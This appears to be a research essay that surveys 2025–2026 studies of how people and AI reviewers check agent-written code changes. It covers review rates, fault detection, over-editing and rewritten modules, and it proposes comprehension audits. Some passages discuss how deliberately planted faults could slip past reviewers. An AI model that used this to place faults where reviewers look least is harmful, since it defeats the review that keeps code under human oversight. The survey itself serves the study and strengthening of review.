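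Some people favour code they are told a human wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. AI models had written both patches, but participants were told after choosing that one was written by a human and the other by an AI. Most ignored the labels, but some switched to the patch labelled as human-written. The experiment measured which patch people preferred, not whether they could find a fault. Distrust of AI-written code helps a reviewer catch a silent defect only if it leads them to test the right case.

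### What range the evidence supports

The table gives the detection rates for planted faults before any warning. For Dissanayake and colleagues, it includes only defects that participants also fixed.

| Study | What people reviewed | Fault | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Diff of about 140 lines | SQL injection | 65% |
| | | Ordinary logic bug | 52% |
| | | Unchecked quantity | 21% |
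| Fregnan and colleagues | Diff with several files | Discount bug | 61% in first file, 36% in last |
| | | Missing "break" | 52% in first file, 43% in last |
| Tufano and colleagues | Whole short program | Mixed issues | Median of 50% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Agent's new function | Silent defects | 39%, from 8% to 75% by task |

A reasonable estimate is that one reviewer who doesn't know the program catches roughly 35 to 65% of ordinary faults in a short diff. For faults that are unfamiliar or depend on an unusual case, the rate could plausibly be 20% or less. Studies of diffs and studies of whole programs found similar average rates, but the people, faults and tasks all differed, so the similarity doesn't show that using a diff makes no difference. None of these studies planted the same fault in a patch and in a regenerated version and compared how often reviewers caught it.

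Real reviewers could do better than these figures. They often know the program, have more at stake, and can ask the author questions. A team may also use more than one reviewer. If two people each had a 21% chance of finding the unchecked quantity and worked independently, at least one would find it 38% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because people often miss the same flaws.

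Reviewers may well catch fewer defects in practice, too. The tasks were short, and larger changes are harder to review. Every participant in the diff experiments had a fault to find, whereas a working reviewer may read many sound changes in a row. Braz and colleagues also excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review.

The average detection rate is a poor guide to how often reviewers would catch sabotage. The researchers chose faults that resemble honest mistakes, and in several cases adjusted the task so that it was neither trivial nor impossible. A saboteur would choose faults that reviewers rarely notice and put them where reviewers pay least attention. The low end of the range is therefore a better starting point for estimating how often reviewers catch deliberate faults, though even that may be too high.

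A small diff also has fewer places for faults, a benefit that detection rates don't measure. If a change introduces n faults and reviewers catch each with probability p, then on average n(1 − p) get through. At a detection rate of 50%, an average of half a fault would get through if a diff introduced one, and two if a regenerated module introduced four. Regeneration could therefore let more defects into a program even if reviewers read the new code as well as they read a diff.

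## Do people still review the changes that AI agents write?

In the largest recent samples, a person looks at most of the agent-written changes that public projects merge. But that person is often the developer who launched the agent, and many approvals come without a comment. A readable diff protects a program only if somebody reads it, so if reviewers already approve an agent's patches without looking, regenerating the code does little to weaken review.

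### Public projects

The lowest estimate of human review comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). A person took part in reviewing only 15.9% of them. AI agents alone reviewed another 22.7%, and the remaining 61.4% had no recorded review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and analysed reviews from January to July 2025.

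These figures don't show that people neglected agents' code in particular. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. In the other projects, they took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests, so the rate depended heavily on the project. Duma and colleagues also counted a review only if it included a comment, so they would have missed a reviewer who read every line and approved the change without commenting.

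Agent-written and human-written pull requests differed more in what people wrote on them than in how often people took part. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written pull requests. The other comments did not all evaluate the code either, since they included "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

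In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) found a much higher and rising rate of review. They sampled 2,860 projects with at least ten stars and followed their merged pull requests until February 2026. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share without review was roughly 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. The study counted a review by the pull request's own author as human review.

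Projects that sometimes skipped review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. The refactoring figure is the most relevant to regenerated code, because regenerating a module whose requirements haven't changed is an extreme form of refactoring.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) used a stricter definition, counting only formal reviews by someone other than the author within eight weeks. It examined 2,135 open-source AI projects from October 2025 to June 2026, with early 2024 as a comparison. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of merged pull requests that carried traces of AI use and 79% of the others. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so it probably comes from a few very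 busy projects.

In the same projects, 42 accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Part of the drop comes from newer projects joining the sample, since the June rate was 44% in projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues did not check whether AI wrote this code, but the accounts show how little human review there can be at high volume.

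Unreviewed merges continued after the Carnegie Mellon data ends. Amplifying, a website that tracks public pull requests by AI agents, found a human reviewer on 55.7% of 230 merged pull requests in May and June 2026, and on 45.5% of 268 in July and August. The samples are too small to establish a decline, but they make it unlikely that nearly every agent-written change now gets a human reviewer.

### A company that set out to double its output

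In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

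The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Nearly all of the drop came from reviews with a written comment, which fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed near 50%. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

Reviewers worked at least as much as before, though they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The company produced about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Even with the smaller share, the growth in volume meant that people reviewed well over twice as many pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting.

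He and colleagues compared the same person's AI-authored and other pull requests from the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, people were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones and wrote about 9% more comments on them. The fall in review affected the company's code as a whole, rather than AI-written changes in particular.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, which makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. The decline is weak evidence that lighter review did no harm, because developers only undo a change after someone notices a problem, so silent defects and well-hidden sabotage would not show up in this measure.

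Automated reviewers may be catching some of the problems that people no longer look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change at Anthropic before it can merge. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people or tests to find.

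### Why the figures disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted.

| Study | Pull requests | What counts as human review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents', merged or not, early 2025 | A comment by a person | 16% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents', merged, February 2026 | Any human review, even by the author | About 88% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | With traces of AI, merged, June 2026 | Formal review by another person | 71% |
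| He and colleagues | All at one company, April 2026 | Any human review, with or without a comment | 68% |

The projects and dates differ too, and each team counted only the AI use it could detect. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in just 17% of pull requests by spring 2026, so many of their "non-AI" changes were probably AI-written. That may be one reason the two groups look so similar.

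The hardest choice is how to classify the developer who launched the agent. The count below applies the average proportions that Agarwal and colleagues found across projects to 1,000 merged pull requests of each kind. The top row is well above the 12% for February 2026 because it averages over the whole period and gives every project equal weight.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
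|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 345 | 305 |
| Only the author, or the agent's launcher | 401 | 215 |
| One other person | 46 | 187 |
| Several people | 208 | 293 |

If we treat the agent as just a tool and whoever launched it as the author, 254 (46 + 208) of the agent-written pull requests had an independent review, compared with 480 (187 + 293) of the human-written ones. This makes agents' code look badly under-reviewed.

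If the agent is instead counted as the author and the person who launched it as a reviewer, the 401 pull requests that only the launcher looked at become independently reviewed, which brings the total for agents' code to 655. The total for human-written code is still 480, so agents' code looks better reviewed than people's, even though nobody has read any more code.

The launcher is somewhere between an author and an independent reviewer. They didn't write the code, so they may well spot a mistake in it. But they chose and described the task, so they are likely to share any misunderstanding in the description. In the shop example, a launcher who had forgotten the guard against double charging would have no reason to look for it. For sabotage, the first way of counting is safer, because a dishonest developer could tell the agent to write harmful code and then approve it.

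### Whether reviewers grow laxer

Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, to see how individual reviewers change as they gain experience with agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 between reviewers' first and last tenth of reviews. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

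Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain this better than a justified increase in trust, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. I would expect some of that pattern anyway if the code were improving, since good code needs fewer comments. All four of the main agents were updated during the period, and nobody measured the quality of their code. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

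This trend and the one Agarwal and colleagues found can both be true, although they present the two as opposites. They studied whether anyone reviews a change, while Yu and colleagues studied how people behave when they review one. A project could start requiring a review for every agent-written pull request while its reviewers put less effort into each. The two study periods also barely overlap, because most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found came after July 2025.

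People also leave fewer comments per changed line in AI projects than they used to. Among pull requests that a person had reviewed, Bodkin and colleagues counted 4.13 human comments per thousand changed lines in January 2024 and 1.82 in June 2026 for those without traces of AI. For those with traces of AI, the June 2026 figure was 1.44. Much of the decline comes from larger pull requests, so it overstates any decline in attention. Their monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 350 changed lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Some of the extra lines may be in files that nobody would normally read, such as machine-generated ones.

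Other evidence suggests that people scrutinise AI-written code more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could also mean that the code needed more correction.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Most said agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample was not representative of all developers. At the leading AI companies, some people now read very little code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

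The evidence suggests that people still review a large share of agent-written changes, and may review more code in total than before, but give each line less attention. Regeneration could therefore still reduce human review, though how much depends on the team. At the company that doubled its output, the clearest loss would be review of the fifth of pull requests on which a person still wrote something. Some silent approvals also follow a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which ones.

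### Approval without understanding

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites this figure and argues that approval rules assume a human author who remains available to explain the change. A reviewer or auditor could ask that person what they did and why. When an agent's session ends, that option is gone, and the approver may be the only person who could answer questions about the change.

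Sometimes the recorded reviewer is itself an AI. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examines agents' fixes for slow software, describes 283 agent-written pull requests in the project crewAI. On 220 of them, a maintainer's account posted a comment stating that "a crew of AI Agents" made the review. On 162 of those, this was the only comment from anyone but the author. Anyone who simply counted reviews from accounts other than the author's would mistake all of these for human reviews.

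An approved diff also doesn't show what else the agent did while writing the code, which may include deleting data or reading a password. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a theory of why people approve code they don't understand. More code means more reviewing, which leads people to skim and wears down their motivation. AI-written code looks polished, which makes them less wary. It can also be hard to judge even with full effort, because no human planned it and nobody can explain the intention behind it. Shallow review then leaves the team knowing less about its own program, a gap the researchers call comprehension debt, and this makes the next review harder.

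According to the theory, whether review gets worse depends on the reviewers' skill and on how the team organises review. Suspicion of AI-written code can make people read it more closely, and a team can reserve human review for risky changes. The effect of fully automated review on quality remains contested.

Agarwal and colleagues built this theory from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, which AI models helped sort. They tested none of the theory's 67 proposed relationships, and people who write online about code review are probably not typical reviewers. Still, the theory's account of comprehension debt seems plausible, and regeneration could add to that debt by making reviewers' knowledge of the old code out of date.

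Many reviewers already want more than code before they spend time on a change. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The respondents generally did not reject pull requests just because AI wrote them, but they wanted a limited scope, an explanation that fits the project, testing beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. These conditions make it more likely that somebody understands the change, though a contributor can have an agent write a convincing explanation.

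Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible, at short notice and without letting them use AI to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to explain what the team built and why. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem.

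An invented example in the paper shows how such a gap could survive ordinary review. A team has built a program that tries different ways of training a model and automatically passes on the best result. A person has reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody at the audit knows whether one has.

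The auditors could detect a widespread problem by checking a random sample of contributions. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. The method is untried and far too slow to replace the review of individual changes.

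Auditors question people about how a program works, so they don't need a diff. A team could use the same method for regenerated code, but a pass would apply only to the version the team explained. If an agent then rewrote the module from scratch, the team's answers about its edge cases might no longer be true.

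## What happens to review when most lines change at once?

When an agent rewrites a module, the diff no longer shows a reviewer which changes matter. To be as sure of the result as before, the reviewer has to read the whole module, which could be 50 times as many lines. Nobody seems to have measured how many more faults reviewers miss as a result. But when agents fix bugs in existing projects, they usually rewrite far less than a whole module, and by one measure most models leave less unnecessary code than human developers do.

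### Why the diff stops helping

Suppose an agent regenerates a 600-line module to make a change that a programmer could have made by editing 12 lines. The agent chooses different names and divides the work between functions differently, so few of the new lines match old ones. Most of the matches are lines found in any program, such as blank lines and closing brackets. The diff therefore shows nearly 600 lines removed and nearly 600 added.

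With the 12-line patch, the reviewer could assume that the other 588 lines worked as before, but after the rewrite they can't assume that about any line. If the diff shows a removed check, the reviewer has to search the new code for an equivalent, perhaps under another name. If it shows an added condition, they have to search the old code to see whether it is new. The intended change makes up about 2% of the diff, and the agent may have worked it into the design in such a way that no particular 12 lines contain it.

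The new code also gives few hints about where to look. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that AI-written changes look equally confident throughout, so reviewers can't match their effort to the risk. One reviewer surveyed for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) described looking for "errors of omission", meaning lines that should have changed but didn't. In a regenerated module, reviewers also have to check whether the new code has dropped behaviour it should have kept.

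An agent that writes out a whole file makes review harder when it changes lines it could have copied. If it copies most of the lines exactly, the diff is still small. There has been a good reason for models to write out whole files. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model solved 57% of editing tasks on average when trained to output complete code. The same model solved 33% when trained to output standard diffs with line numbers, largely because it got the line numbers wrong.

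### The reading load

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, measured how long people took to review a change of about 100 lines. The median was 831 seconds when all of it came in one pull request, or about 8.3 seconds per line. The table applies that rate to the 600-line module, assuming that the new version is the same length and shares almost no lines with the old one.

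| What the reviewer reads | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, new lines only | 12 | 1 min 40 s |
| Patch, old and new lines | 24 | 3 min 20 s |
| Regenerated module, new lines only | 600 | 1 h 23 min |
| Regenerated module, old and new lines | 1,200 | 2 h 46 min |

The ratio is 50 to 1 either way, but that exaggerates the difference, because a careful reviewer of the patch would also read some of the code around it. If the reviewer read 100 unchanged lines, the patch would take about 15 minutes to review, and the new module only five times as long.

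However, the times for the module are probably too short for a thorough review. At this pace, reviewers in the experiment found fewer than half of the planted faults, and few people could maintain it for 83 minutes. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review covered more than 200 lines. Some of that drop could be because large changes contain fewer defects per line. The article recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, so the module would take two or three sittings.

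### What large changes do to human review

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers the same change both as a patch and as a rewrite and compared the faults they found. di Biase and colleagues came closest, by testing the effect of reviewing two unrelated changes together. They asked 28 developers and students to review changes to a small arcade game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other was a refactoring that affected all the enemies. Half of the participants got both changes in a single pull request, and the other half got them in separate ones.

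The researchers had planted three faults. The 14 people with the combined pull request found them 20 times in total, and the 14 with separate ones found them 17 times, a difference that could easily be chance. But the first group also reported six problems that didn't exist, while the second reported one. One participant, for example, wrongly complained that only one class used a method. Combining the changes seems to have confused people without making them miss more faults.

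This is only modestly reassuring about regeneration, because the groups were small and both read the same 100 or so lines. Regeneration adds hundreds of lines and mixes intended changes with incidental ones. Other studies are less reassuring. Di Biase and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reviewed small changes significantly better than long, complex ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that unrelated changes make reviewers more likely to miss critical ones.

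Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare small and large versions of the same fix and choose which was easier to review. The developers saw 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing where they came from. In about 95% of the cases where a majority chose one repair, it was the one with less excess editing. The study did not test which faults people found.

The size of a change may matter less if the code is clear. In a study by Iannone and colleagues, participants who chose between security patches said readability influenced them more than the number of changed lines. However, the patches in each pair were similar in size, so size had little chance to affect the choice. A regenerated module might well be easier to read than the old one, but the reviewer would still have to compare the two.

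### AI reviewers and large diffs

There is much more data on how size affects AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests them on CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. The tasks include 1,000 from 98 public projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company. Each is a real pull request that introduced a bug. In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge, and in the rest someone reported it afterwards.

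The agent gets the diff, the pull request's description, and the project as it stood at the time, but isn't told that there is a bug. It can search the project and run code before ranking its comments by severity. It succeeds if at least two of three AI judges decide that one of its top five comments identifies the known bug. The researchers checked 40 reviews themselves and agreed with the judges almost every time.

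The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in public projects, at about $3 per review. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

Agents performed up to 25.5% worse on the private repositories than on the public ones. About a fifth of the gap arose because fewer of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff (22.8%, compared with 46.1%). To recognise bugs that were not visible there, an agent had to know something about the project, look at other files, or run the program.

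The researchers then estimated how the odds of success varied with each feature of a task, holding the others constant. When the diff was one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale), the odds were 0.591 times as high, which would lower an agent's chance of catching a bug from 70% to 58%. If the bug was visible in the diff, the odds were 2.621 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 72%. These are correlations, and something the researchers didn't measure could account for part of them.

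Regeneration could therefore help or hinder an AI reviewer. Nearly the whole module appears in the diff, so more of its faults are visible there, including the removal of an old safeguard. But the diff is also far larger, which could make those faults harder to find. CRBugBench can't show which effect would be stronger, because half of its pull requests changed fewer than about 190 lines and few are likely to be complete rewrites.

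Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most of the bugs they missed were in files they had opened. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition didn't do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it should, yet every agent accepted it. This mistake is worrying for regenerated code because that code also comes with a specification of what it should do.

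CRBugBench tests AI reviewers, so it is only indirect evidence about people. It examines size because earlier studies had found that size made human review harder, and the agents showed the same pattern. That makes the pattern more believable, but the effect on people could be much larger or smaller. Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain and worse at catching severe bugs.

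The researchers also report that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This follows from how they built the benchmark, in which humans had caught every bug in one half and none in the other. They did not test humans and agents working together.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much steeper decline in another test of AI reviewers. A score that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms fell from between 0.66 and 0.80 on small diffs to 0.07 or less on diffs of more than 50 lines. But the test combined artificial examples with real pull requests that were about 20 times larger, so size was not the only difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.066 on the real pull requests, yet it caught about a third of the bugs in CRBugBench's public projects, where most changes are longer than 50 lines. The drop in scores probably has as much to do with the test as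 with the size of the diffs.

### How much agents rewrite without need

These problems matter less if agents rarely rewrite code unnecessarily. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They graded human developers' patches for the same tasks the same way.

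On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Of the additional edits, 61% were to tests and 13% to documentation, and these were welcome or at least harmless to review. The typical model changed slightly fewer lines of program code than the developer. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and the other three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

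Agents and developers were also about equal on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages. There, however, 58% of the agents' extra edits were program code, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more code that the tests didn't need.

The comparison depends on how one decides which code is needed. Going by the tests, a third of the developers' own code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, which is hard to believe. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, in which an AI model wrote extra inputs to test whether undoing a block changed the program's behaviour. Under this check, the developers' unneeded share fell to 3%, and agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers instead of 2.3 points better. But the check used the developer's patch as the standard, which favours developers. The safest reading is that current agents leave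 roughly as much unneeded code as people do when they fix bugs in existing projects.

Reviewers can't ignore the unneeded code. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues checked, about 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on inputs the tests didn't cover.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar difference in size. Successful patches from 28 AI repair systems on the same benchmark had a median of 122% more changed lines than the developers' patches. Goel's results suggest that much of such a difference can be tests and documentation, so patch size is a poor measure of needless rewriting.

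Zhu and colleagues found heavier rewriting when models repaired short broken functions. They examined the 530 working repairs with the most excess editing from five leading models. In 63% of them, the model had solved the task again instead of fixing the existing code. In 35%, it had also changed the function's results or side effects, even though every test still passed. The setting probably explains much of the contrast with Goel's study. These functions averaged about ten lines, so a model could easily rewrite one, and the request to "fix and complete" the function may have encouraged rewriting.

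How much code a model changes may also depend on which model wrote it. In *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), five models each wrote their own versions of functions from Rust projects. Every model then made the same requested changes to its own versions and to the others'. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, changed their own code less in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. In one example, a model needlessly renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" in another model's code. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model in the study, showed no such pattern.

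All five models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for the best current agents. If it does, a team that switches to a new model could see its diffs grow for reasons unrelated to the work.

### Getting agents to change less

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. When Zhu and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.5's excess editing fell by nearly half. But other studies suggest that such instructions are unreliable. Luo and colleagues found that repair systems explicitly told to make minimal changes produced patches about as large as those from systems without that instruction. They were comparing different systems, though, so the instruction may have helped some of them. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), every model was instructed to edit as little as possible, yet only 40% of GPT-5.1-Codex's edits were necessary, compared with 72% of Claude Sonnet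 4.5's, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

Training seems to work better. Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model for repairs that worked and penalised it for changing more than the known fix required. It did about a quarter as much excess editing as when they rewarded only working repairs, and it fixed slightly more bugs. Zhong and colleagues used a similar method to roughly halve the size of another small model's edits, but their model returned the code unchanged in a fifth of cases and sometimes failed to carry out a required renaming. Both groups trained smaller models than most teams use.

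A team can also trim a patch after the agent has finished, and Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to do this. Patches from four repair systems originally changed an average of 242% more lines than the developers' patches, and trimming reduced that excess to 4%. The number of solved problems stayed the same or rose in almost every setting.

Simpler methods of trimming trade off removing unneeded code against keeping patches working. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to justify each part of their own patches and drop whatever they couldn't justify, the agents removed about a third of the unneeded code and broke 1.8% of the patches. An automatic method removed every block that could be deleted without causing the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests to fail. It removed two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and it broke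 11% of the patches. In the shop example, this method would delete a new guard against double charging if nobody had written a test for it.

All of these remedies depend on having old code to preserve. They can stop an agent from turning a small fix into a rewrite, but they don't help a team that has deliberately regenerated a module from scratch, because the new version can't be reduced to a smaller patch.

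### Splitting the change into a stack

A stack is a series of pull requests in which each builds on the one below. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* illustrates this with a 1,721-line change that adds product search to a shopping assistant. Agents submit the product data first, then the search service, then the connection to the assistant, and finally the display, instead of submitting everything in one pull request. Reviewers look at the top of the stack to see the goal and then review from the bottom up. Someone who knows the data can review that layer without checking the display.

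The four layers still average about 430 lines, more than four times what Google calls a reasonable size in its guide. Stacks also take some maintenance. If a reviewer asks for a correction in the bottom layer, someone has to reapply the layers above it to the corrected version and rerun the checks. GitHub warns that its button for reapplying layers creates unsigned commits, which causes trouble in projects that require signatures.

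GitHub's example is a new feature, so there was no earlier version to compare it with. Splitting up a regenerated module is harder, because each new part has to work with parts the team hasn't replaced yet. The reviewer still has 600 lines to read. Judging by di Biase's experiment, smaller pull requests might reduce false alarms without helping reviewers find more faults.

A more useful split would separate the rewrite from the new requirement. The team would first regenerate the module from the old specification and make sure it behaves as before. Then it would make the intended change as an ordinary patch, which a reviewer could read in a few minutes. This follows Google's rule of keeping refactoring apart from bug fixes. The first diff would still be huge, but reviewers would have a simple standard for judging it, since the program's behaviour shouldn't change. The benefit disappears if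 the team regenerates the module for every new requirement.

### Comparing structure instead of lines

Some diff tools compare the structure of two versions of a program instead of their lines. They turn each version into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its loops, conditions and other parts fit together, and list the parts added, removed, moved or altered. If an agent has only reformatted the code or moved a function, this list can be much shorter than an ordinary diff.

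Cheng and colleagues note that tools of this kind, such as GumTree, typically ignore changes to spaces and comments. That spares reviewers some noise, but it can also hide the deletion of a comment that explained why a safeguard was there.

When an agent rewrites code from scratch, the structure usually changes along with the text. Zhu and colleagues got almost the same ranking of their training methods whether they measured excess editing by comparing text or syntax trees. This is weak evidence about review, but it suggests that a rewrite doesn't look much smaller when you compare structure instead of text.

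In the shop's payment function, for example, the original called the bank from one place inside a "for" loop, while the regenerated version calls it once before a "while" loop and again inside it. A structural tool would report that one loop and the guard against double charging had been removed and another loop added. It couldn't show that the two loops retry a refused payment in the same way, so the reviewer would still have to work that out, as with the ordinary diff.

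## Does regenerated code behave like the code it replaces?

Regenerated code usually passes the tests that the old code passed, but it often loses behaviour that no test or document covers. In one trial, agents replaced outside packages in 180 cases, and 99.8% of the projects' existing checks still passed. In another, agents rebuilt programs from short descriptions, and the new programs matched the originals on only 56% of sampled transactions.

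### What the old code knows

Treude argues that working code may hold knowledge that the requirements, tests and other surviving records lack. Fowler (2026), in *The Implementation Remembers*, lists where such knowledge tends to sit: arbitrary-looking retries, oddly exact timeouts, defensive checks, and special cases whose purpose becomes clear only when someone removes them. Someone may have chosen a 17-second timeout for a good reason, then left without recording it. Some of this code is junk, but an agent told to clean it up cannot tell which parts. *AgentModernize* (2026) makes the same point about old billing software, whose business rules sit in conditional branches, exception handlers and configuration files.

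Treude cites the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that the people who developed a program have the understanding needed to extend it, and that neither code nor documentation can fully convey that understanding. This partly supports regeneration, because if Naur was right, a team that keeps its old code still loses the understanding when the developers leave. But the old code, including safeguards like the shop's guard against double charging, keeps working whether or not anyone understands it.

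Treude's lost retry safeguard is an invented example, so it can't show how often this happens. Several experiments from 2026 give some idea.

### Rebuilding a change from its description

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), both at Meta, tested whether a written specification can carry everything that matters about a change. They took 72 changes that developers had made in a company's internal sessions with a coding agent. For each one, an AI model read the conversation and the diff and wrote a specification, leaving out code and file names unless the agent rebuilding the change could not discover them. A second agent, which had seen neither the conversation nor the diff, then implemented the change again from the specification and the project as it stood before the change. The original diffs averaged about 42,000 characters and the specifications about 7,000.

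Each rebuild got a score out of 6:

score = 3 × (share of test commands passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + 1 if a judge accepts the whole

The test commands came from the developer's session. Each task also had about ten conditions, which were statements of required behaviour, for example that the program must count a failed read separately from a failed delete. An AI model derived the conditions from the conversation, the diff and the developer's summary, without using the specification. The judge, also an AI model, decided whether the rebuild as a whole did what was requested in the conversation. Paltenghi and Chandra kept only tasks on which the original code passed the tests and met the conditions.

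| What the rebuilding agent received | Average score | Passed the tests | Met the conditions | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own summary | 4.23 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Extracted specification | 5.06 | 72.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| Specification after refinement | 5.74 | – | – | – |

The averages cover the 68 tasks that the graders finished. The average score of 5.06 out of 6 includes partial credit; only 37 of the 68 rebuilds (54.4%) passed all three parts.

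The developer's summary did worse because its intended readers have the code in front of them. One developer had rewritten a tool that deletes leftover records. The summary explained the main idea clearly but left out the rule that a record owner is skipped only when both of its lists are empty. The agent working from the summary skipped the owner when either list was empty. The summary also left out which build dependency to switch, so the agent's version never compiled, and it scored 0.5. The agent working from the extracted specification scored 6. A contributor's description of a change in a prompt request is likely to resemble the developer's summary more than a specification that a model wrote from the finished code.

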